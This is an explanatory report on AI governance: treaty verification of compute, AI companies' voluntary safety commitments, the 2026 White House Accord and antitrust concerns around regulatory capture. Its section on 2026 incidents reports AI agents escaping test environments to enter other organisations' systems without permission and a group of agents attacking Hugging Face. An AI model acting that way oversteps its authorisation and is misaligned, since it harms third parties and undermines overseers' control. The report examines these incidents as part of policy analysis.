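- Devices on the network could copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the owner's declaration.
- Sensors could measure power use while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work.
- Whistleblowers could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could look for violations independently.

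Suppose a developer declares that a data centre spent three months training one model. Inspectors could repeat some of the training steps on computers both sides trust and compare the results. They could also check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity the centre used. If the equipment reported only whether the declaration was true, it would work much like the sensor at the missile factory, and the developer could keep its code and data secret.

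### What remains unproven

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on the use of thousands of chips over several months, but that cheats could probably get around both the chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. States would also need to get trusted chips from suppliers they trust, who may be hard to find if the rival controls the factory.

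*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid that problem with a separate device that records all traffic entering and leaving a group of chips, but its design is only schematic. The highest level of AI auditing would include surprise inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous checks for deception. Auditing at this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible, according to an assessment cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

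Whistleblowing requires no new technology, and Pasechnik did more to expose the Soviet germ programme than any inspector. Scher suggests secure channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those from the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. But Biopreparat, part of that Soviet programme, kept its secrets for years despite its enormous staff. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are.

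Inspectors could prove that a training run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations and still not know whether the resulting model was dangerous, because tests cannot yet certify a model as safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear arms control, where experts could use physical measurements to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside.

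### Smaller runs and hidden sites

Even perfect monitoring of known data centres would miss a secret one. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public information (permits, company documents and satellite images) to locate data centres containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and access to company records should find more. Epoch also linked 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners.

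Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret site just too small for satellites to find reliably could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

Better algorithms make an AI treaty harder to monitor. If they halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, it would fall to one thirty-second of the original amount after five years. About 310 chips, using around 0.3 megawatts, could then do the job in a month and might fit inside an ordinary commercial building. McBride and Thierer also cite this trend when they contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose scarce and costly components make treaties easier to monitor.

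A treaty could lower its threshold as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues examined proposals to review the threshold at intervals ranging from a few months to a year. But a lower threshold would cover more companies and require searching for smaller sites, and states could argue over the terms again at each revision. Developers could also move work outside the limit, as navies did with cruisers, especially if the treaty counted only the main training run and ignored later improvements.

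Some proposals would therefore also restrict research on algorithms. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such a ban, from code reviews to undercover operations. He cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithmic methods in two leading models took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could find every group of chips that small.

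But discoveries made on a few chips often fail at larger scale, so a secret team would still need bigger and more visible experiments to build a leading model. Scher also estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers are worth monitoring. Monitoring would become harder if AI systems took over the research, because people can copy a program and hide it far more easily than they can hide a skilled scientist.

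Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about chips that inspectors already know about, because a government could cut the power to a whole site if other checks failed. They consider only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. A state that could cut the power might still refuse to let a foreign inspector do it.

### Research that rivals could share

States could start by developing verification equipment together, before they agree on any limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of cooperating on verification with those of cooperating on three other areas of technical work: shared protocols (such as rules for reporting incidents), research infrastructure and the evaluation of AI models. The risks are that cooperation might advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival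 catch up, reveal secrets or make sabotage easier.

Evaluations can be risky to share because a method for drawing out a model's full abilities may also show a rival how to improve its own models. Tests of cyberattack skills may reveal what a government knows about weaknesses in its networks. Shared computers bought for safety research can also be used to train dangerous models. A method for checking how much computation a training run used has much less effect on what AI can do.

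Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, but they do not conclude that rivals should avoid the other two. They still see risks in verification. Work on chip security could reveal sensitive designs, and a partner could hide a flaw in the equipment and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing verification tools in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

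Rival states have cooperated on nuclear weapons before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch would harm both. The two countries later tested methods of nuclear verification together. American and Chinese researchers also collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries.

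The comparison rests on the researchers' judgement, and they did not set out to measure the benefits of each area. It also concerns joint research, which is easier to accept than inspection. A government might help design a sensor and still keep it out of its military data centres. But joint work would deal with one obstacle, because neither side would have to trust equipment the other built alone.

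### Would a breach have consequences?

Trager and colleagues' proposal for an International AI Organization includes a ban on chip sales, which would be the closest match to Montreal's trade limits. Because chips have so few suppliers, the ban could put strong pressure on most countries. The threat is weaker against China, because the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips.

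Offering to relax those restrictions might work better, much as payments from the ozone fund helped bring in poorer countries. But a country could keep using its chips for years after breaking the treaty, and the sales would strengthen a rival in the meantime. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips could allow more sales without giving up the restrictions' security aims.

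AI also lacks the substitutes that made the ozone treaty easier to accept. A manufacturer that gave up CFCs could sell another refrigerant, while a developer that cancels its best model may have nothing as good to sell. Rules that require tests or better security are closer to the ozone case, since the developer can still release its product. Developers would also gain less by breaking these rules, so in Coe and Vaynman's model the rules would need less intrusive monitoring than a cap on capabilities.

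Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting how states use technologies in the dead zone. A treaty might ban AI-run attacks on power grids, for example, without limiting the models that could carry them out. Inspectors would not need to enter laboratories, though victims would still have to identify the attacker. The main weakness of such a rule is that other states can respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for an attack on a power grid, but the rule would offer no protection against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

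## Do companies keep their voluntary safety commitments?

AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023, but governments have yet to agree on a treaty that limits frontier AI. A company may profit from breaking a promise that no one enforces, but it can also lose employees, customers and its reputation. The older chemical and nuclear power industries tried to govern themselves after disasters, and their records give some idea of how far the risk of such losses keeps companies to their promises.

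### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and other subjects. Members assessed their own progress, and the association set no explicit penalties for those that fell behind.

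Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic-release records that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. After joining, they cleaned up no faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found signs that they did so more slowly. Emissions were falling across the industry, so the association could truthfully report that its members were improving.

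The programme may have done better on accidents. In two studies published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that Responsible Care raised toxic air pollution at members' plants by about 16% relative to similar plants owned by non-members, but cut accidents by about 69%. Members had more reason of their own to prevent accidents, because an explosion can wreck the owner's plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. The exact figures deserve some caution because both estimates rely on statistical methods to separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins.

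Nuclear operators went much further. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994), a book about INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that one more serious accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry. Every year or two, INPO inspects each site with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. It grades the plants, and company heads learn the results in front of their peers. The industry's insurer made INPO membership a condition of cover.

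Rees argues that INPO's influence depended partly on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and not on peer pressure alone. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

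AI developers resemble nuclear operators in that a disaster at one company could bring harsh regulation on all of them. But most American electricity companies at the time had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to each other. AI companies compete directly, and their early commitments were more like Responsible Care than INPO.

### The White House commitments of 2023

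In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted eight commitments at the White House. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments down into specific practices and gave each company credit for those it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero there.

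The scores measure how much outsiders can check, which is less than the public might assume from a promise made at the White House. A company that scored zero on securing its weights may have had good security and published nothing about it, and a company could earn credit for describing a badly designed test.

The study also lacks a comparison with non-members like King and Lenox's, because nearly every leading American developer signed. Some of the promised practices were already common, so a good score may reflect what a company would have done anyway. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the commitments.

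### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a more demanding promise, and others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

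Twelve companies had published frameworks by 2025, so most of the signatories at least produced a document. xAI, Elon Musk's company, published a draft by the February deadline and promised a revised version within three months, but didn't publish it until August.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any frameworks gave a figure for how much risk the company would accept, or named the capabilities that would make it stop development.

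SaferAI campaigns for stricter risk management, so its criteria are more demanding than the Seoul text. But the missing thresholds were central to what the companies had promised, and without them nobody can show that a company has broken its promise to stop.

Vague wording led to disputes even over simple matters such as timing. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model widely available in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety documentation until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Both sides could defend their reading because the commitments call for transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results.

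### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies' frameworks allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor does not have similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the danger. Anthropic's policy already had a similar provision.

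These clauses resemble tit-for-tat, since a company that kept its safeguards whatever its rivals did would give them no reason to keep theirs. But each company judges for itself whether a rival has fallen short, and a mistaken judgment could lead both to lower their standards.

Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that once a rival had released a dangerous model, a second one would add little risk. This argument is plausible for misuse, because a terrorist needs only one unguarded model, but it is much weaker for loss of control. If two unsafe models each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, so the second model would nearly double the risk.

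Anthropic had made a stronger promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023. It said it would pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team takes more safety precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic's revised rule follows the same pattern, so it permits the company to continue development in a close race, when a pause would be most valuable.

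Anthropic changed the policy openly rather than breaking it in secret, so outsiders could see the change and criticise it. But anyone who had relied on the 2023 pledge, such as a rival deciding how cautious to be, learned that a developer can withdraw such a promise just as it becomes hard to keep.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. In the most serious incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

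In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting AI development to slow down. One was this attack, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own.

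OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to improve safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In a simple prisoner's dilemma, no company would do this while its rivals kept working. But OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, since another attack could have led to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. The company would have borne a good part of the damage itself, as chemical companies do when their plants have accidents.

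The public knows about these incidents mainly because the companies or the victims reported them. The companies deserve credit for that openness, but outsiders cannot tell how many similar cases went unreported.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September essay set out three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals. The same day, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would "do the same" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*, 2026).

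Anthropic began to carry out the promise 33 days later. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, now had access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval.

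Anthropic may still remove some kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models work. METR can say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. Only METR has this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

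Embedded evaluators speed up the discovery of a breach and give outsiders evidence about a company's conduct that doesn't come from the company. Amodei cites as a precedent the supervisors who have long worked on banks' premises. Unlike a bank, which cannot send its supervisor away, Anthropic granted METR's access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the evaluators but thinks the companies have not delivered everything that "employee-like access" implied. He attributes this more to trade secrets and inconvenience than to bad faith. Chemical companies also raised concerns about trade secrets with treaty inspectors. A well-meaning developer may therefore keep an evaluator away from its most valuable research, where the most dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first.

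### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

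| Layer | Who is responsible | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls** | Developers of the models | Monitor capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent unintended access to other systems |
| **Internal oversight** | A separate team in the company | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults |
| **Outside review** | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls from outside |
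| **Board oversight** | An independent committee of directors | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them |

The layers are meant to get bad news to people who can act on it. An engineer who discovers a faulty safeguard may work for a manager with a launch date to meet, but the auditor reports to directors who can overrule that manager. This improves on the 2023 commitments, which included no regular outside audit of a company's controls.

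Business Standard points out that the accord has no common auditor and no agreed method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the tests may differ widely. An auditor that depends on a company for its fees has a reason to avoid offending it, a known problem in financial auditing and credit ratings. INPO reduced that problem by applying one set of criteria to every plant. The AI companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so common methods may follow.

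Companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of making its measures law later.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and set dates for the main steps. The White House statement, reported by CNA (2026), lists xAI under the name SpaceX.

| Date | Step | Strength of the promise |
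|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal monitoring team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Agreed |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Committed |
| **31 January 2027** | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | The companies "will aim" to do so |

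The deadlines let outsiders partly check whether the companies keep their promise. In January, anyone will be able to ask the six companies who their auditors are. It will take longer to learn whether the auditors are any good, and the minimum standards could be weak. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the deadlines still carries no penalty.

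### Restraint, with a request for rules

On 30 November, three days before that meeting, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both published new statements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks one company's restraint can spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people.

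The need to recruit would give companies a reason to keep their promises without any regulator, as long as skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety. The evidence for this is Amodei's own account, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they expect Anthropic to like the answer. Recruits can also judge only what they can see, so a company may impress them with a published safety policy and quietly skip a test without putting them off.

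Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights and more assurance that the model would behave as intended, and that no particular incident caused the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Smaller research projects continued, so the company will recover part of the lost time.

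Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, so the rule leaves it considerable discretion.

A costly delay should persuade rivals more than a signature on an open letter, but only if they can see it. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training begins. It adds that Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. METR's team might be able to confirm the dates from inside the company.

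The delay came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic may have waited because it was ahead, which would fit the revised policy. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying in October that the company had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding back another model, Mythos, from February to June. Protecting its weights also serves Anthropic's interests, because a thief could otherwise get a very expensive product for nothing. These decisions show that the company will accept some losses, but they are weak evidence of what it would do if it were behind.

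Amodei himself doesn't want the public to depend on such decisions. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that thezvi quotes with approval. In September he had recommended voluntary standards mainly because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November he proposed a federal law with five elements:

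- Companies would assess risks before training a model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it.
- Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models and could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- Limits on speed would prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors. At first, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for that work.
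- Companies could not train or deploy models above set capability levels without adequate safeguards.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI complained of making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

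OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/16 each time, its perplexity per word is 16. But models usually predict fragments of words, and each company divides words differently. Suppose a second model predicts words equally well but splits each one into two fragments, giving each correct fragment a probability of 1/4. The probability of the whole word is still 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, but the perplexity per fragment is 4. The same threshold would therefore represent different levels of predictive ability at different companies unless they agreed on the text and the unit of measurement.

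OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity results despite their commercial value. This would give rivals some information about its progress, although they couldn't verify the figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

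Diario TI also notes that OpenAI's statement doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Amodei would leave those matters to law and a regulator. OpenAI relies on an agreement among developers, which has the same enforcement problem OpenAI describes when it complains about its rivals. Neither company expects to stay cautious alone indefinitely. Critics accuse both of seeking rules to protect themselves from competitors, but a company that really feared a race would also ask for common rules, so the request alone is poor evidence of motive.

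### Kept, revised and untestable

The AI promises made since 2023 have had very different fates:

| Promise | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Apply stronger safeguards to models that might help make weapons** (Anthropic, 2023) | Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after narrowing the security rule shortly beforehand | Mostly kept |
| **Publish a safety framework** (Seoul signatories, 2024) | Twelve companies had done so by 2025 | Kept by most |
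| **Admit embedded evaluators** (Anthropic, 2026) | METR's team started within weeks, with some limits on access | Partly kept |
| **Pause if safeguards fall behind** (Anthropic, 2023) | Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 | Revised |
| **Give 20% of computing power secured by 2023 to research on controlling superintelligence** (OpenAI, 2023) | Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that share, and OpenAI disbanded it | Apparently broken |
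| **Stop if risks become intolerable** (Seoul signatories, 2024) | Most frameworks set no measurable limit | Too vague to test |
| **Give priority to research on AI's risks to society** (White House, 2023) | Companies publish such research, but nobody defined how much would be enough | Too vague to test |

A simple calculation helps explain the pattern. A selfish company keeps a promise if *C* is less than *qH*, where *C* is the cost of keeping it, *H* is the harm to the company's reputation if others discover a breach, and *q* is the probability that they do. Publishing a document costs little and everyone can see whether it exists, while a long pause costs a great deal. When a promise is vague, *q* is close to zero because nobody can prove a breach. If *C* rises, a company can also openly revise its promise, which usually does less damage than being caught breaking it.

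If *H* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.5, the company will accept a cost of up to 0.75. If an outside auditor raises *q* to 0.8, the company will accept a cost of up to 1.2. Better audits, like those planned under the White House Accord, could therefore make companies keep more of their moderately expensive promises. But even if detection were certain, this company would not accept a cost above 1.5 without an added penalty.

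### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. Companies can show they comply with the Act by following the code, and those that refuse can expect more questions from the European Commission.

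The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about 165 billion dollars, so its maximum fine would have been roughly 5 billion. In the calculation above, a fine *F* raises the cost a company will accept from *qH* to *q*(*H* + *F*). With *q* at 0.8 and *H* at 1.5, a company would accept a cost of 5 if the fine were at least 4.75.

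OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta could have done the same if copyright had been its only objection. Meta later signed the White House Accord, which suggests it is more willing to make safety promises when no regulator can use them against it.

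The code still lets developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, although the Commission can challenge their reasoning. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it has less power over models that developers keep for internal research. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether it would impose a large fine on an American company.

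Making commitments legally binding may also lead companies to promise less. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to a million dollars for each violation. thezvi complains that Anthropic responded by writing a separate document to comply with the law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company has good reason to keep its more ambitious goals out of a document that a court can enforce. Legislators who want companies to do more than they would choose to must therefore write minimum requirements into the law.

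## Do safety standards favour the companies that write them?

A legal minimum standard binds even the developers that can least afford to meet it, and the companies asking for one are often the largest. Critics therefore accuse the leading AI developers of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to benefit the firms those rules govern. The accusation can be true even when a rule makes the public safer. Mandatory tests for whether a model helps people build biological weapons might prevent an attack and also put a start-up out of business, and a company that would welcome both results can campaign for the tests on safety grounds alone.

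### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, if its rivals' costs rise enough. The rivals then sell less or charge more, which lets the company win customers or increase its own prices without having to bankrupt anyone.

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay 10 million dollars a year for a safety audit. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning 10 billion dollars and 20% for one earning 50 million. If half of each extra dollar of revenue is profit, the larger company recovers the cost once the law brings it another 20 million dollars in sales, or 0.2% of its revenue. It might gain that much if a few small competitors left the market.

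Oliver Williamson, another economist, had studied a similar case in coal mining. A small coal company accused the miners' union and the large mine owners of agreeing on wages that small mines could not pay. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers, so high wages hurt them less.

The audit example assumes that an audit costs every company the same, but a simple model would probably be cheaper to audit than a frontier one. It also leaves out the benefits. If the small company's model could help someone cause a billion dollars of damage, the audit might be worth requiring even if the company closed. An unequal burden is a reason to look for a cheaper rule that protects people equally well, but it doesn't show that the original rule is bad.

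### Baptists and bootleggers

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described the politics of such rules in 1983. His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it closed the legal shops for a day. The two groups did not have to cooperate. Politicians could give the Baptists' respectable reason for voting for the ban without mentioning the reason the bootleggers gave them.

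Commercial backers can also influence the form of a rule. In the late 1970s, American regulations made new coal-fired power plants remove much of the sulphur from their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists backed the requirement because they wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner western coal. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in 1981 that a simple limit on emissions would have been cheaper. A similar warning sign in AI would be a law that required a procedure only the leading companies use, even if a small developer could demonstrate the same safety another way.

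The leaders of an AI company may sincerely fear a catastrophe and also expect a safety rule to weaken their competitors.

### The charge against the leading developers

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was harming start-ups. The dispute returned in September 2026, when Amodei asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that developers could discuss safety. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the companies wanted "barriers to entry", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also feared a waiver would strengthen the largest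 developers.

Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic supported a California law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. This second argument is weaker, because start-ups that train their own frontier models are competitors, and Anthropic could gain from a rule that burdened them but not the start-ups that buy access to Claude.

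OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a strict California AI safety bill, in 2024. This is evidence against simple regulatory capture, because more of the leading companies should have supported the bill if safety rules reliably protected them. But a company can oppose a state law that is expensive to comply with and still want a cheaper federal one that suits its existing practices.

China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, has made a similar complaint about American companies. It compared Amodei's plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

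### Exempting small developers

Exempting small companies protects the smallest developers better than medium-sized ones, which may have the best chance of challenging the leaders. California's 2025 law counts a developer as large only if it has more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under a similar revenue threshold, a company earning 50 million dollars would avoid a 10-million-dollar audit. A company just above the threshold would pay about 2% of its revenue, 20 times the share paid by a company earning 10 billion.

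Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by a former OpenAI chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. A compute threshold would cover such a laboratory once it trained a large enough model, but could miss a smaller model specialised in something dangerous. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave the risk from smaller models as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, which applied only to very large and expensive models.

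Models with openly published weights make the problem harder, because anyone can copy them and cheaply train away their safeguards. A developer can also imitate a stronger model by training a new one on the stronger model's answers (distillation). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open models were only 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities by mid-2026. An exempt company could therefore release a model with abilities that had required strict safeguards at a larger company less than a year earlier.

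Many start-ups opposed SB 1047 even though they were too small for it to cover. They built products on open models from larger companies, and feared that those companies would stop publishing model weights if they became liable for how others used them.

A rule could instead require a cheap screening test of every developer, and a full audit only of those whose models showed dangerous abilities. If the test cost 100,000 dollars, a company with 50 million dollars in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the test. Governments could also pay for the test. This approach would target the danger more directly than a size threshold, but it depends on the test reliably finding dangerous abilities.

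### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Some agreements, including price-fixing and usually agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", meaning that a court will not consider the reasons for them.

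The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

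Competitors have much more freedom when they lobby. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that they may campaign together for a law even if they want it to hurt their rivals, and it applied the same principle in the coal case. So if Sacks was right about Anthropic's strategy, it was probably legal. But companies could break the law by agreeing among themselves to adopt the same rule they could legally lobby for.

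The legal risk depends on what they agree to do:

| What rivals do | Example | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Share safety information** | Warn each other about a method of stealing models | Usually lawful if it is technical and leaves out prices, costs and product plans |
| **Adopt a common test** | Agree how to measure whether a model helps people build weapons | Rule of reason, with more risk if the test excludes competitors unfairly |
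| **Agree on the pace of release** | Promise that nobody will release a stronger model for six months | Possibly illegal per se, whatever the motive |

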